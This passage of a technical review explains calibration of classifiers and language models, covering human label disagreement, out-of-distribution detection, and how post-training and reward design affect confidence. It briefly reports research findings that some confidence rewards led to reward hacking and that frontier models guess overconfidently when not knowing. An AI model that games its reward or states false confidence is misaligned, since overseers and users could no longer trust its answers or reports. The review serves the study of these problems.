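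Peterson, Battleday and colleagues (2019) measured this disagreement in *Human uncertainty makes classification more robust*. They collected 511,400 judgments on the 10,000 test photographs of CIFAR-10, about 51 per photograph, and called the resulting dataset CIFAR-10H. They then further trained networks already trained on CIFAR-10's ordinary labels, using several kinds of label, and compared the outputs with the human judgments on held-out images. These are the cross-entropies for three of the networks.

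| Labels in the further training | VGG | DenseNet | PyramidNet |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original agreed labels | 0.54 | 0.59 | 0.51 |
| Blends of two images and their labels ("mixup") | 0.47 | 0.36 | 0.49 |
| Proportions of human judgments | 0.34 | 0.32 | 0.28 |
| Single labels drawn at random from the judgments | 0.35 | 0.31 | 0.28 |

The setup in the last row is closest to what the theorem assumes. Each label is still a single class, but it is drawn from the distribution of human judgments, and cross-entropy training matches that distribution about as well as when it is given the proportions directly. The poor match in the first row therefore comes from the labelling rule, not the loss. Some of the improvement may also come from discouraging extreme outputs, since mixup does this without human judgments and achieved most of the gain for DenseNet.

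Training on the human proportions slightly raised the loss on CIFAR-10's original labels, from 0.11 to 0.13 for PyramidNet. This is expected when the two kinds of label have different correct probabilities.

The human proportions are not a perfect standard either. Peterson and colleagues asked people to answer quickly as well as accurately, so some of the disagreement must come from careless clicking. They also chose CIFAR-10 partly because its images, only 32 pixels square, make people disagree. With sharp photographs of distinct objects, nearly everyone gives the same answer, so the choice between an agreed label and a random viewer's label matters much less.

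### Classes missing from the list

Softmax outputs sum to one over the listed classes, so they can only describe cases in which one of those classes is correct. If u is the probability that none of them is, the best softmax output for class k is

P(k | x) / (1 − u)

Suppose a photograph has a 2% chance of showing a cat, a 1% chance of showing a dog and a 97% chance of showing neither. The best outputs for a cat-or-dog network are 0.667 and 0.333, which do not reflect the 97%. Fakour, Mosleh and Ramezani (2024), in *A Structured Review of Literature on Uncertainty in Machine Learning*, give the example of a picture of a cactus, for which such a network might output 0.15 and 0.85.

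They also consider a photograph that contains both animals. Softmax outputs of 0.5 and 0.5 look like indecision, even if the network has clearly detected both. Separate sigmoids could distinguish indecision from two clear detections, because each sigmoid depends on its own logit rather than on the difference between the two.

| Logits for cat and dog | Softmax | Separate sigmoids |
|---|---|---|
| 6 and 4 | 0.881 and 0.119 | 0.998 and 0.982 |
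| −6 and −8 | 0.881 and 0.119 | 0.002 and 0.0003 |

The sigmoid outputs in the first row fit a photograph of both animals, and those in the second row fit a photograph of a cactus, but softmax gives the same outputs in both rows.

*Beyond Toy Benchmarks* (2026), a paper on recognising plant diseases, compares a softmax layer with five independent sigmoids. It argues that softmax can inflate confidence on images that belong to no class, because a higher output for one class necessarily lowers the others.

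The argument is correct about the formula, but training may not make use of the extra freedom. If every training photograph shows exactly one of two animals, the "cat" sigmoid only has to separate cats from dogs. No training example has a target of 0 for both sigmoids, so training doesn't ensure that a photograph of a cactus will get two low outputs. Developers can add photographs of other things, either with a target of 0 for every sigmoid or with a softmax class for "none of the above". The outputs then depend on which other things they include and how many.

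### Calibration on new populations

A forecast that is calibrated at one site can be miscalibrated at another, even if the class posterior for every input is the same at both. In the earlier example of a clinic, a quarter of the patients had a 0.9 risk of appendicitis and the rest had a 0.1 risk, so a forecast of 0.3 for everyone was calibrated. Suppose half the patients at a second clinic are high-risk. Patients with the same measurements still have the same risk, but 50% of patients now have appendicitis, so the forecast of 0.3 is too low. A forecast of each patient's true risk would be calibrated at both clinics.

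This is covariate shift, in which some inputs become more common but P(class | input) does not change. The correction for changed class frequencies doesn't work here because the mix of patients within each class has changed too. High-risk patients make up 75% of the ill at the first clinic and 90% at the second.

In *Can You Trust Your Model's Uncertainty?* (2019), Ovadia, Nado and colleagues ran the first large comparison of calibration under shift. They distorted test photographs in 16 ways, including blurring, at five strengths each. The table shows the median ECE across the distortions and the upper quartile, which a quarter of the distortions exceeded.

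| Method | CIFAR-10, median | CIFAR-10, upper quartile | ImageNet, median | ImageNet, upper quartile |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary softmax | 12.7% | 28.8% | 10.2% | 16.4% |
| Temperature scaling | 4.9% | 18.0% | 7.2% | 12.9% |
| Dropout left on | 3.4% | 17.4% | 4.3% | 10.9% |
| Average of ten networks | 3.7% | 11.0% | 3.2% | 5.3% |

Ovadia and colleagues fitted the temperature on undistorted images. It still helped on distorted ones, but the error grew quickly as the distortions became stronger. Averaging the predictions of several networks was the most robust to distortion, and five networks gave most of the benefit. When they randomly replaced some of the recorded categories in a test of ad-click prediction, temperature scaling raised the median ECE from 9.7% to 11.3%.

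Artificial distortions may not represent the changes in data that occur in practice. In *Where are we with calibration under dataset shift in image classification?*, Roschewitz, Mehta and colleagues (2025) trained 420 models on eight tasks with realistic shifts, such as mammograms from a different scanner and wildlife photographs from new places. Averaging networks helped here too. Networks built from a foundation model, a large network already trained on a broad collection of images, were consistently better calibrated than networks trained from scratch.

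Surprisingly, they improved a single network's calibration under shift by adding photographs of textures, which had nothing to do with the task, to the images used to fit the temperature. About one texture for every ten ordinary calibration images worked well. A plausible explanation is that the textures raise the temperature and so lower confidence on all inputs. That would help calibration where accuracy has dropped but hurt it elsewhere, and calibration on familiar images did often get worse. For averages of several networks, which are already less confident, adding textures often made calibration worse under shift too.

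Shift can even improve calibration if a network starts out underconfident, because it tends to lower accuracy more than confidence. Hekler and colleagues tested their six architectures on ImageNet-V2, a newer set of photographs collected by ImageNet's original procedure. ECE rose by between 1.6 and 5.1 percentage points for the older models but fell by between 2.2 and 3.7 points for the newer ones, which had been underconfident on the original photographs. If a network is right 86% of the time with an average confidence of 77%, and a shift lowers these to 76% and 75%, the gap shrinks from nine points to one, although the network makes more mistakes. After further training on images of skin lesions, the newer models lost this advantage, and their ECE rose with their error rate, as it usually does.

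Results from one field may not hold in another. *Beyond Accuracy* (2026) tested models for satellite images and found that those pretrained on satellite data were overconfident throughout and had a higher ECE than those pretrained on ordinary photographs in all 15 combinations of distortion and strength. However, training on ordinary photographs often includes blurring the images and changing their colours, which resembles the distortions in the test, so the difference may not come from the subject of the pretraining images.

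### Two Gaussian classes at x = 10

A classifier can be right to be nearly certain about an input far from its training data, although people often say it should be uncertain about any such input. The blood measurement from earlier has a mean of +1 in the ill and −1 in the healthy, with a variance of 1 in both groups, so the log odds of illness are 2x. At x = 10, a value almost nobody has, the log odds are 20 and the probability of illness is 0.999999998, so near-certainty is correct.

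Now suppose the standard deviation is 2 in the healthy group. The log odds at x = 10 become

−(10 − 1)²/2 + (10 + 1)²/8 + log 2 = −24.7

and the probability of illness is about 2 in 100 billion. The patient is now almost certainly healthy.

Data near the centre may not show whether the variances are equal. At x = 0.5 the probability of illness is 0.731 with equal variances and 0.700 with unequal ones, and it would take roughly 800 patients with measurements close to 0.5 to tell these apart with reasonable confidence. Suppose the variances are unequal but all the training data lie near 0.5. A logistic regression that matches the true log odds and their slope at x = 0.5 will give almost perfect probabilities on the training data. At x = 10, however, its logit will be about 9.2, so it will output a probability of 0.9999 for illness, which is the wrong answer there.

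An extreme measurement can also be evidence that the list of classes is incomplete. With equal variances, x = 10 is nine standard deviations from the mean of the ill and eleven from that of the healthy. Suppose one person in a million belongs to a third group, perhaps because of a faulty instrument, and this group's readings are spread evenly between −50 and 50. A reading near 10 is then about 20 billion times more likely to come from this group than from the ill. It was correct to be nearly certain of illness only if there are exactly two groups.

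### ReLU networks far from the data

Deep networks can extrapolate in the same way as the logistic regression. *Why ReLU networks yield high-confidence predictions far away from the training data* (Hein, Andriushchenko and Bitterwolf, 2018) proves this for networks whose hidden units use the ReLU function, which replaces negative numbers with zero and leaves positive ones unchanged.

Such a network divides the space of inputs into a finite number of regions, and within each region every logit is a weighted sum of the inputs plus a constant. Take an input x and multiply it by a growing number α. Because there are only finitely many regions, αx eventually enters one and never leaves it. From then on each logit has the form

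aₖ = αsₖ + cₖ

where sₖ and cₖ do not depend on α. The gaps between logits therefore grow in proportion to α, and softmax gives almost all the probability to the class with the largest sₖ. For example, let the slopes be 0.3, 0.2 and 0.1 and the constants zero. At α = 10 the logits are (3, 2, 1) and the top output is 0.665. At α = 100 they are (30, 20, 10) and it is 0.99995.

This happens in almost every direction, as long as no two classes have identical weights within a region, which Hein and colleagues consider a very weak condition. Temperature scaling only delays it. With a temperature of 10, the network reaches a confidence of 0.99995 at α = 1,000 instead of 100.

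Hein and colleagues also proved the opposite for radial basis function networks, which Richard and Lippmann had tested in 1991. The bell-shaped functions in these networks shrink toward zero with distance, so every logit approaches zero and each of K classes gets a probability close to 1/K. With two Gaussian classes of equal variance, such a network would give a probability of about 0.5 at x = 10, where near-certainty is correct. The design of both kinds of network determines how confident their outputs become far from the data, so that confidence is not evidence about the true probability.

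The theorem does not apply directly to photographs, because their pixel values are bounded, so α cannot grow without limit. Pearce and colleagues add that multiplying the pixel values of a handwritten digit only makes it brighter, and it is not obvious that a network should be less confident about a brighter 7. Experiments are therefore needed to determine whether networks are overconfident on unfamiliar photographs.

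### Ranking errors and foreign inputs

Hendrycks and Gimpel ran such experiments in 2016. Besides testing whether networks give higher confidence to correct answers than to incorrect ones, they tested whether networks give lower confidence to out-of-distribution inputs, meaning inputs from outside the training population. Their main measure, AUROC, is the probability that a randomly chosen familiar input has higher confidence than a randomly chosen out-of-distribution one. Guessing scores 50% and a perfect ranking scores 100%.

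| Training data | Foreign inputs | Mean confidence on foreign inputs | AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|
| Handwritten digits | Random noise | 91% | 90% |
| Handwritten digits | Printed letters | 92% | 85% |
| CIFAR-10 photographs | Photographs of scenes | 72% | 95% |
| Newspaper text | Blog text | 93% | 61% |

The first row shows that confidence can rank inputs usefully without being a correct probability. An average confidence of 91% that noise is some particular digit is absurd as a probability, but most real digits had even higher confidence, so confidence still separated the two groups well. AUROC depends only on the order of the scores. Raising every score to the tenth power would turn 0.99 into 0.90 and 0.91 into 0.39 without changing AUROC.

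Ranking also gets harder as inputs become more alike. In the last row, the network labelled words with their parts of speech, and the language of blogs and newspapers was similar enough that confidence was little better than guessing at telling them apart. AUROC for separating right from wrong answers on familiar images fell from 97% on digits to 93% on CIFAR-10 and 87% on CIFAR-100.

### Why the ranking works moderately well

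If softmax confidence captured no epistemic uncertainty, it should score about 50%, or chance level, at detecting unfamiliar inputs. It does better than that, and Pearce and colleagues found two reasons why.

The first is the arrangement of the last layer's weights. Each class has a weight vector, and its logit is high when the previous layer's activations point in the same direction. Training spreads these vectors out almost evenly, which leaves wide regions between them where no class has a clear lead. Pearce and colleagues trained small networks on three digits, with the vectors either fixed in various arrangements or trained freely. All the networks classified about 99.5% of digits correctly, but only those with evenly spread or freely trained vectors were good at detecting pictures of clothing as unfamiliar.

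The second reason is that a deep network mainly extracts features that distinguish its training classes. Unfamiliar inputs tend to have fewer of these features, or unusual combinations of them, so their activations are usually smaller. This shrinks the logits and lowers confidence, as a higher temperature would. To test this, Pearce and colleagues gave a digit-reading network about 100 million random black-and-white patterns. The patterns with the highest confidence all contained fragments resembling digits.

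Pearce and colleagues also measured how much different causes contribute to the ranking's failures. They trained a ResNet on each of five image datasets and used the other four as foreign inputs. Softmax entropy had an average AUROC of 88.4%, while a detector that estimated how common the last layer's activations were in training reached 92.6%. They attributed the 4.2-point difference to foreign inputs in regions of high confidence and to training images that are genuinely ambiguous. They attributed the remaining 7.4-point gap to 100% to foreign inputs with the same activations as familiar ones, which no calculation on the outputs can separate. The 7.4-point figure may be too high, because it also includes any errors in their estimate of how common the activations were.

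If their estimates are roughly right, the runaway extrapolation described in Hein and colleagues' theorem is not the main problem for ordinary photographs. A pretrained network did much better, with an average AUROC of 99.5%. But its datasets included satellite images, pets and flowers, which are easy to tell apart, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of pretraining.

### Recent benchmarks

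Softmax confidence performs less well on harder tests. *Exploiting Local Flatness for Efficient Out-of-Distribution Detection* (2026) compares many detectors on five sets of out-of-distribution images. Softmax confidence had an average AUROC of 81.6%, ranging from 72.1% on the hardest set to 88.4% on the easiest. ReAct, which limits unusually large activations, averaged 87.2%. Another specialised method, based on distances between activations, did worse than softmax confidence, averaging 66.7%.

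Temperature scaling raised the average from 81.6% to 83.4%. It never changes the predicted class, but with more than two classes it can change which of two inputs has the higher confidence. Suppose one input has a single rival class, with a logit 1 below the top class's, and another has ten rivals, each with a logit 4 below. Their confidences are 0.731 and 0.845. Halving the logits changes these to 0.622 and 0.425, which reverses their order.

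A detector with an AUROC above 80% can still miss many foreign images. If an engineer sets the threshold so that 95% of familiar images pass, an average of 57% of the foreign images in this benchmark also pass. Larger networks let fewer through, but still too many. *Out-of-Distribution Detection Methods Answer the Wrong Questions* (2025) reports that on one test, 77% of foreign images passed with a ResNet-50 and 56% with a very large Vision Transformer.

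The effect on a user depends on how common foreign images are. With the 57% figure, if one image in a hundred is foreign, about 0.6% of the images that pass will be foreign. If half are foreign, the proportion is 38%. The confidence scores and the threshold are the same in both cases, so a user can't tell from a score alone how likely an accepted image is to be foreign.

### Softmax against Monte Carlo dropout

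Monte Carlo dropout, Gal and Ghahramani's method of leaving dropout on and averaging many passes, should in principle handle unfamiliar inputs better than plain softmax. Holm, Wright and Augenstein (2022) compared the two on five text datasets in *Revisiting Softmax for Uncertainty Approximation in Text Classification*. To save time, they applied dropout only near the end of the network and used 50 passes.

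Softmax and dropout ranked predictions by uncertainty almost equally well. On a set of news articles with 20 topics, Holm and colleagues removed the 40% of articles with the least certain predictions and scored the rest with F1, a measure of accuracy that gives each topic equal weight. F1 rose from 0.858 to 0.974 with softmax and from 0.859 to 0.970 with the better of two dropout measures. Calibration was also similar, with ECEs differing by less than one percentage point on every dataset, but dropout took at least ten times as long.

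The difference appeared when Holm and colleagues added random noise to the numbers representing each article, which made softmax highly overconfident compared with dropout. This agrees with the image experiments, where methods equally well calibrated on familiar inputs can differ in calibration under shift. It is a single test, though, and they did not try temperature scaling. Ovadia and colleagues' results also suggest caution about dropout near the end of a network. On distorted CIFAR-10 photographs, dropout in the last layer alone had a median ECE of 13.6%, slightly worse than the 12.7% for ordinary softmax.

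## Token probabilities in language models, before and after further training

The text classifiers in Holm and colleagues' tests chose among a short list of labels. The language model behind a chatbot chooses among all the tokens in its vocabulary, often more than 100,000, but it ends in the same softmax layer. Developers pretrain it with the same cross-entropy loss on a huge collection of text, where the label at each position is the next token. The theorem about class posteriors therefore applies, so each output can be read as the probability that its token comes next in text like the training text.

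A token probability is a probability about text, which can differ greatly from the probability that a statement is true. Suppose 30% of the passages that begin "The capital of Australia is" continue with "Sydney". The correct output for "Sydney" is then 0.3, although the capital is Canberra. Lowering this output to zero would increase the model's loss.

### One answer in two wordings

Even when the training text contains no errors, the largest output can be a poor guide to how much probability the model assigns to an answer. Suppose someone asks who the first US president was, and the model assigns 0.4 to "Washington", 0.4 to "George Washington" and 0.2 to "Thomas Jefferson". These answers start with different tokens, so the softmax confidence at the first step is 0.4, although the model puts 0.8 on the right answer. The entropy is 1.055 nats over the three wordings but only 0.500 over the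 two people. If writers use the two forms of the name equally often, nothing is wrong with the outputs, because they describe the choice of words as well as the choice of president.

The probability of a whole answer is the product of its token probabilities, so it tends to fall as the answer gets longer. A sentence of 20 tokens with a probability of 0.95 each has a probability of 0.36. Small errors in the token probabilities also accumulate. *Entropy-Aligned Decoding of LMs for Better Writing and Reasoning* (2026) points out that a low cross-entropy per token may, in the worst case, give little control over how random a model's long texts are.

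### Multiple-choice questions

Multiple-choice questions avoid the problem that an answer can be worded in several ways, because each option has a letter and each letter is one token. In quizzes in the training text, the correct letter usually follows "Answer:", so the probability of a letter as the next token is almost the same as the probability that its option is correct.

*How Can We Know When Language Models Know?* (2020) found that T5, a leading model of the time, was poorly calibrated on question answering, and that phrasing each answer in several ways improved its calibration. In *Language Models (Mostly) Know What They Know* (2022), Kadavath, Conerly and colleagues tested pretrained models from Anthropic with 800 million to 52 billion parameters. When the prompt labelled the answer options with letters, the largest models were well calibrated on a broad range of tests, including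 some on which they made many mistakes. Calibration improved with model size and when the prompt included five solved examples.

The result depended on a complete list of options. When Kadavath and colleagues replaced the last option with "none of the above", accuracy and calibration got much worse, and 20 solved examples did not fix this. The 52-billion-parameter model chose the new option too rarely. Questions with this option require judging each answer by itself, instead of only comparing the answers as in ordinary multiple-choice questions.

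They also showed the model a single proposed answer and asked whether it was true or false. The largest model was well calibrated on answers taken from existing tests, except for some overconfidence near 0 and 1. It did worse on answers it generated itself, where the probability of "true" tended to stay close to 0.5 unless the prompt included solved examples.

OpenAI's *GPT-4 Technical Report* (2023) made a similar measurement before and after post-training, the further training that turns a pretrained model into a chatbot. On part of MMLU, a set of multiple-choice questions in 57 subjects, the pretrained model's probabilities for the four answer letters closely matched how often each was correct. Post-training "hurts calibration significantly", according to the report. The model had not become less knowledgeable, as its reported exam scores averaged 73.7% before reinforcement learning from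 human feedback (RLHF), a part of post-training, and 74.0% after it.

Kadavath and colleagues' models also looked badly calibrated after RLHF, but dividing the logits by a temperature of 2.5 largely corrected this on three tests. The main problem was therefore that the probabilities were too concentrated on the top answers, as in the image networks of 2017. They warned that more intensive reinforcement learning might cause miscalibration that a temperature can't correct.

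*Capabilities of GPT-4 on Medical Challenge Problems* (2023) reports a more favourable result for GPT-4. On questions from US medical licensing exams, GPT-4 was right 93% of the time on answers to which it gave an average probability of 0.96. Its predecessor, GPT-3.5, was right only 55% of the time on answers with a similar probability. The GPT-4 figure covers only answers with very high confidence, so it doesn't contradict the miscalibration that OpenAI found over the whole range.

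### A reward for correct answers

In reinforcement learning, the model generates answers, a grader scores them, and the algorithm changes the weights to raise the average score. In RLHF, the grader is usually a second model fitted to people's preferences. For mathematics and coding, it is often a program that gives 1 for a correct answer and 0 for a wrong one. Neither objective is the likelihood of observed labels, so the proof that the best outputs equal the class posterior no longer applies.

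Suppose that, among questions the model can't tell apart, answer A is correct 60% of the time, B 30% and C 10%. If the model generates answer k with probability pₖ and that answer is correct with probability qₖ, the expected reward is Σₖ pₖqₖ.

| Probabilities for A, B and C | Expected cross-entropy | Expected reward |
|---|---|---|
| 0.6, 0.3, 0.1 | 0.898 | 0.46 |
| 0.9, 0.08, 0.02 | 1.212 | 0.566 |
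| 1, 0, 0 | infinite | 0.6 |

Cross-entropy is lowest in the first row, where the outputs match the frequencies. The average reward, r, is highest in the last row, because moving probability from B or C to A increases it. The slope of r with respect to logit k is pₖ(qₖ − r). In the first row this is 0.084 for A, so training on the reward raises A's logit even though the slope of cross-entropy is zero there.

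Many developers limit the effect with a penalty for moving away from the pretrained model. If the penalty is β times the Kullback–Leibler divergence from the pretrained distribution, the best new probabilities are proportional to the pretrained ones multiplied by exp(qₖ/β). With β = 0.2, pretrained probabilities of (0.6, 0.3, 0.1) become (0.889, 0.099, 0.012), which is still overconfident.

Direct preference optimisation (DPO) trains on pairs of answers, one preferred and one rejected, without a separate grader. Xie, Liu and Yao (2026), in *Know When You're Wrong*, point out that DPO does use maximum likelihood, but for a different event. Its loss is

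−log sigmoid(β log [r(preferred) / r(rejected)])

where r is an answer's new probability divided by its old one. The sigmoid gives the probability that people prefer one answer to the other, and the loss says nothing about how often the answer should occur. If people always prefer the same answer, a larger ratio always lowers the loss, much as larger weights do on separable data.

### Calibration before and after retraining

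Xie and colleagues trained Qwen3-4B, a small open model from Alibaba, in three ways on the same seven tasks. The methods included supervised fine-tuning, which continues cross-entropy training on chosen answers, and GRPO, a common form of reinforcement learning. For classification tasks, they measured confidence using the probabilities of the listed labels. For open questions, they asked the model whether its answer was correct and divided the probability of "Yes" by the combined probability of "Yes" and "No".

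| Version | Accuracy | ECE |
|---|---|---|
| As released | 78.2% | 16.3% |
| Supervised fine-tuning | 82.0% | 3.4% |
| GRPO | 80.6% | 13.5% |
| DPO | 81.3% | 11.7% |

Xie and colleagues conclude that maximum likelihood training produces calibrated models and that reward-based training makes them overconfident. The first claim has good support, although the fine-tuning data covered the same tasks as the test, including the yes/no question. The second claim needs other evidence, because the released model had already gone through reinforcement learning, and further reinforcement learning slightly lowered its expected calibration error (ECE). They attribute this drop to higher accuracy, which narrows the gap between confidence and accuracy without changing how the model's confidence behaves.

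Xie and colleagues built a system that looks up documents whenever the model's confidence falls below a threshold. With the released model, raising the threshold from 0.1 to 0.9 increased lookups only from 25% to 31% of questions, because most of its confidences were close to 0 or 1. With the fine-tuned model, the same change increased lookups from 2% to 84%, so an engineer could use the threshold to control how often the system looked up documents.

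Not every released model is overconfident on every task. GLM4-9B had an ECE between 1.6% and 8.6% on the four classification tasks without retraining, but between 13.7% and 31.5% on the three tasks with open answers.

A comparison that includes the pretrained model gives better evidence of what post-training does. *Trained on Tokens, Calibrated on Concepts*, by Preetum Nakkiran and colleagues at Apple, tested one version of Mistral-7B after pretraining, after supervised fine-tuning, and after DPO. The model was fairly well calibrated at the first two stages and significantly miscalibrated after DPO. *Restoring Calibration for Aligned Large Language Models* (2025) also found the worst calibration after DPO, and improved it with further fine-tuning.

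Pretrained models can help correct the confidence of post-trained ones. *Your Pre-trained LLM is Secretly an Unsupervised Confidence Calibrator* (2025) used a small pretrained model to adjust the confidence of GPT-4o, which lowered its ECE from 21.2% to 7.0%. On medical questions, the same method lowered the ECE of a Llama model trained with supervised fine-tuning and DPO from 25.2% to 5.4%. Unlike ordinary temperature scaling, the method doesn't require correct answers for the new task.

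### Calibration over meanings

For open questions, Nakkiran and colleagues measured confidence by sampling. They generated 50 answers to each question and grouped those with the same meaning, using a second language model where simple text matching was not enough. The confidence is the share of answers in the largest group. In the example of the first president, about 40 of the 50 answers would name Washington in one form or the other, giving a confidence of about 0.8 rather than 0.4. They compared these confidences with how often the most common answer was right.

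They ran more than 650 such tests on models with 0.5 to 72 billion parameters, using two sets of mathematics problems and two sets of factual questions. Nearly all the pretrained models were well calibrated when they answered in a word or a sentence. The small models were about as well calibrated as the large ones, although they were right less often.

This is surprising because the training loss compares tokens, not their meanings. The explanation extends Błasiok and colleagues' suggestion that ordinary training leaves no simple adjustment that would lower the loss. Here the adjustment is to raise or lower the probability of every wording of an answer together. But a language model generates one token at a time, so it can make this adjustment only if it can estimate how likely each final answer is before generating the first token.

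Nakkiran and colleagues proved that a model is calibrated over meanings exactly when no such improvements exist. They have only partial proofs that pretraining finds the improvements, so they also tested the idea directly. They trained a small add-on to predict the distribution of a model's answers from the question alone. Models whose answers were easier to predict this way were also better calibrated.

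The theory does not guarantee calibration for chain-of-thought answers, in which the model writes out its reasoning before the final answer, because the answer to a hard problem may depend on steps the model hasn't yet written. Pretrained models that used chain of thought were underconfident on mathematics. On school-level problems, their most common answer was almost always right but made up much less than 100% of the samples. Post-trained models that used chain of thought were also underconfident on these problems but overconfident on harder ones. Reasoning can therefore improve a model's accuracy while making its confidence less accurate.

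### Why calibrated models make false statements

A well-calibrated model can still state falsehoods, and Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025) argue in *Why Language Models Hallucinate* that calibration makes some of them unavoidable for a pretrained model. Suppose the training text never gives a certain person's birthday. After the words "Her birthday is", the best a calibrated model can do is give each date a probability of about 1/365. These probabilities are reasonable, but the model then picks one date, which is wrong 364 times out of 365, and the finished sentence doesn't show how uncertain the date was.

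Their general argument turns the language model into a classifier. Take a mixture of half valid statements and half random errors, and label a statement "valid" if the model gives it a probability above a certain threshold. The rate at which the model generates errors is then at least

2 × (misclassification rate) − (valid answers / possible errors) − δ

where the fraction compares the number of valid answers with the number of possible errors. The last term, δ, measures miscalibration. It is the difference between the model's own text and the training text in the share of statements above the threshold. If these shares are 60% and 50%, δ is 0.1, and scaling down all the probabilities above the threshold by a small amount would lower the cross-entropy. Successful pretraining should therefore leave δ close to zero.

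A question about a birthday has 364 possible errors and two valid answers, the right date and "I don't know". With a misclassification rate of 0.3 and a δ of 0.01, the model must be wrong at least 58% of the time. Kalai and colleagues also show that if 20% of the birthdays in the training data appear exactly once, a pretrained model should get at least about 20% of birthdays wrong, even if the data contain no errors. An earlier version of the theorem, in *Calibrated Language Models Must Hallucinate* (2023), did not allow for questions or for answers such as "I don't know".

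A model can escape the bound by answering "I don't know" whenever it lacks a fact, but it would then no longer match its training text, so δ would be large. Kalai, Nachum and colleagues therefore write in the final version of their paper, *Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations* (2026), that aligned models "should be poorly calibrated". Their measure of calibration compares the model's text with the training text, whereas Kadavath and colleagues compared confidence with correctness. A model that answers only when it has a 90% chance of being right, and otherwise declines, would do badly on the first measure but could do perfectly on the second.

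Kalai and colleagues argue that these errors survive post-training because of how developers grade models. Nine of the ten popular tests they reviewed give no credit for admitting ignorance, so guessing always has the better expected score. They propose stating a penalty for wrong answers in the question itself. If a wrong answer loses t/(1 − t) points, answering is worthwhile only when the chance of being right is above t. With t = 0.9, the penalty is 9 points, and an answer with an 80% chance of being right has an expected score of 0.8 − 0.2 × 9 = −1.

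The 2026 paper tested this on Gemini 3 Pro, GPT-5, Grok 4 and Claude Opus 4.5, using 4,326 factual questions. All four declined to answer more often as the stakes rose. But with stated penalties of 3 and 9 points, each scored below zero overall and would have done better by never answering. This is direct evidence that the models were overconfident in deciding when to answer. The test used only their written answers, so it doesn't show whether their token probabilities were also too high.

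### Scoring rules as rewards

Reinforcement learning does not have to produce overconfidence, because the designers choose the reward. Damani, Puri and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Binary Rewards*, had a model write its reasoning, an answer and a confidence q between 0 and 1. With c = 1 for a correct answer and c = 0 for a wrong one, the reward was

c − (q − c)²

The second term is the Brier score, a proper scoring rule. If the answer has a probability p of being correct, the expected reward is

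p − p(1 − p) − (q − p)² = p² − (q − p)²

This is highest when q = p, and among answers rated that way, it is highest for the one most likely to be correct. Choosing a wrong answer because it is easy to rate therefore gives the model no advantage.

Log loss is also a proper scoring rule, but using it in place of the Brier score could encourage deliberate mistakes during training. An answer with a 50% chance of being right and a confidence of 0.5 would have an expected reward of 0.5 − 0.693 = −0.193, while an obviously wrong answer with a confidence of zero would receive 0. The Brier score avoids this problem because its penalty can never exceed 1.

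Damani and colleagues further trained the pretrained Qwen2.5-7B on HotpotQA, a set of questions that require combining facts from several passages. They then tested it on HotpotQA and six other question sets.

| Reward | HotpotQA accuracy | HotpotQA ECE | Other sets, accuracy | Other sets, ECE |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (pretrained model) | 39.7% | 53% | 53.3% | 40% |
| Correctness only | 63.0% | 37% | 53.9% | 46% |
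| Correctness and Brier score | 62.1% | 3% | 56.2% | 21% |

Rewarding correctness alone improved calibration on HotpotQA, where accuracy rose sharply, but made it worse on other datasets. Adding a Brier score term to the reward nearly eliminated calibration error on familiar questions, with almost no loss of accuracy. On the other datasets it halved the error, which was still too large to take the stated confidences literally.

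The pretrained model's ECE of 53% is consistent with Nakkiran and colleagues' finding that models of the same family were well calibrated, because the two studies measured confidence differently. Nakkiran and colleagues measured how often sampled answers agreed, while Damani and colleagues used a number that the model wrote. Cross-entropy training fits that number, like any other generated text, to the numbers people write in similar places, which have no particular connection to the model's own accuracy.

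Damani and colleagues also tested the average softmax probability of the answer's tokens in a model trained for correctness alone, and found an ECE of 36%. The model's reasoning usually determines the answer before the model writes it, so the answer's tokens are easy to predict whether or not the reasoning is right. These probabilities still ranked right answers above wrong ones better than any other method on HotpotQA, with an AUROC of 72% against 69% for the confidence trained with the Brier score.

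A scoring-rule reward can also train the softmax outputs themselves. *Narrow Decision Models* (2026) describes a method for questions with a fixed list of options. The model picks option k with probability pₖ and receives the reward cₖ − pₖ, where cₖ is 1 if the option is correct and 0 otherwise. If the algorithm treats the reward as a fixed number, the average update follows

Σₖ (cₖ − pₖ)∇pₖ = −½ ∇ Σₖ (pₖ − cₖ)²

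which is half the downhill slope of the Brier score. The expected updates therefore lead towards the class posterior, as in ordinary training with squared error. In *SanSi* (2026), a decision model trained with such a reward had a lower ECE than one trained with a supervised loss in all three pairs of runs, for example 7.1% against 10.0%, with similar accuracy. *Narrow Decision Models* nevertheless recommends using the scoring rule directly when the correct option is known, since this reaches the same optimum without the noise of sampling.

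Sampling is harder to avoid when the model has to reason first. Later papers also report difficulties with rewarding written confidence. According to *Beyond Verbalized Confidence* (2026), written confidence scores collapse to a handful of values in practice. It instead reads confidence from the probabilities of two special tokens, and developers can train these probabilities directly. *On the effectiveness of reward functions in reinforcement learning for confidence calibration* (2026) found that some combinations of correctness and confidence rewards led to reward hacking, in which a model earns reward in a way its designers did not intend. *Calibrating LLMs with Semantic-level Reward* (2026) uses rewards to train the model so that agreement among its sampled answers indicates correctness, without requiring a stated confidence.

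Ma, Wen and colleagues (2026), in *Decoupling Reasoning and Confidence*, argue that the updates that improve accuracy conflict with those that improve calibration, so they train the two separately. This is compatible with Damani and colleagues' theorem, which describes the best possible model rather than the steps towards it. Another approach calibrates the written confidence with supervised training before reinforcement learning. *On the Pitfalls of Verbalized Confidence Priors for Calibrating Large Reasoning Models* (2026) found that this lowered the average ECE of all five reinforcement-learning methods it tried. On unfamiliar tasks, however, supervised training alone lowered the AUROC from 65.7% to 61.2%, which means the confidence became worse at separating right answers from wrong ones.
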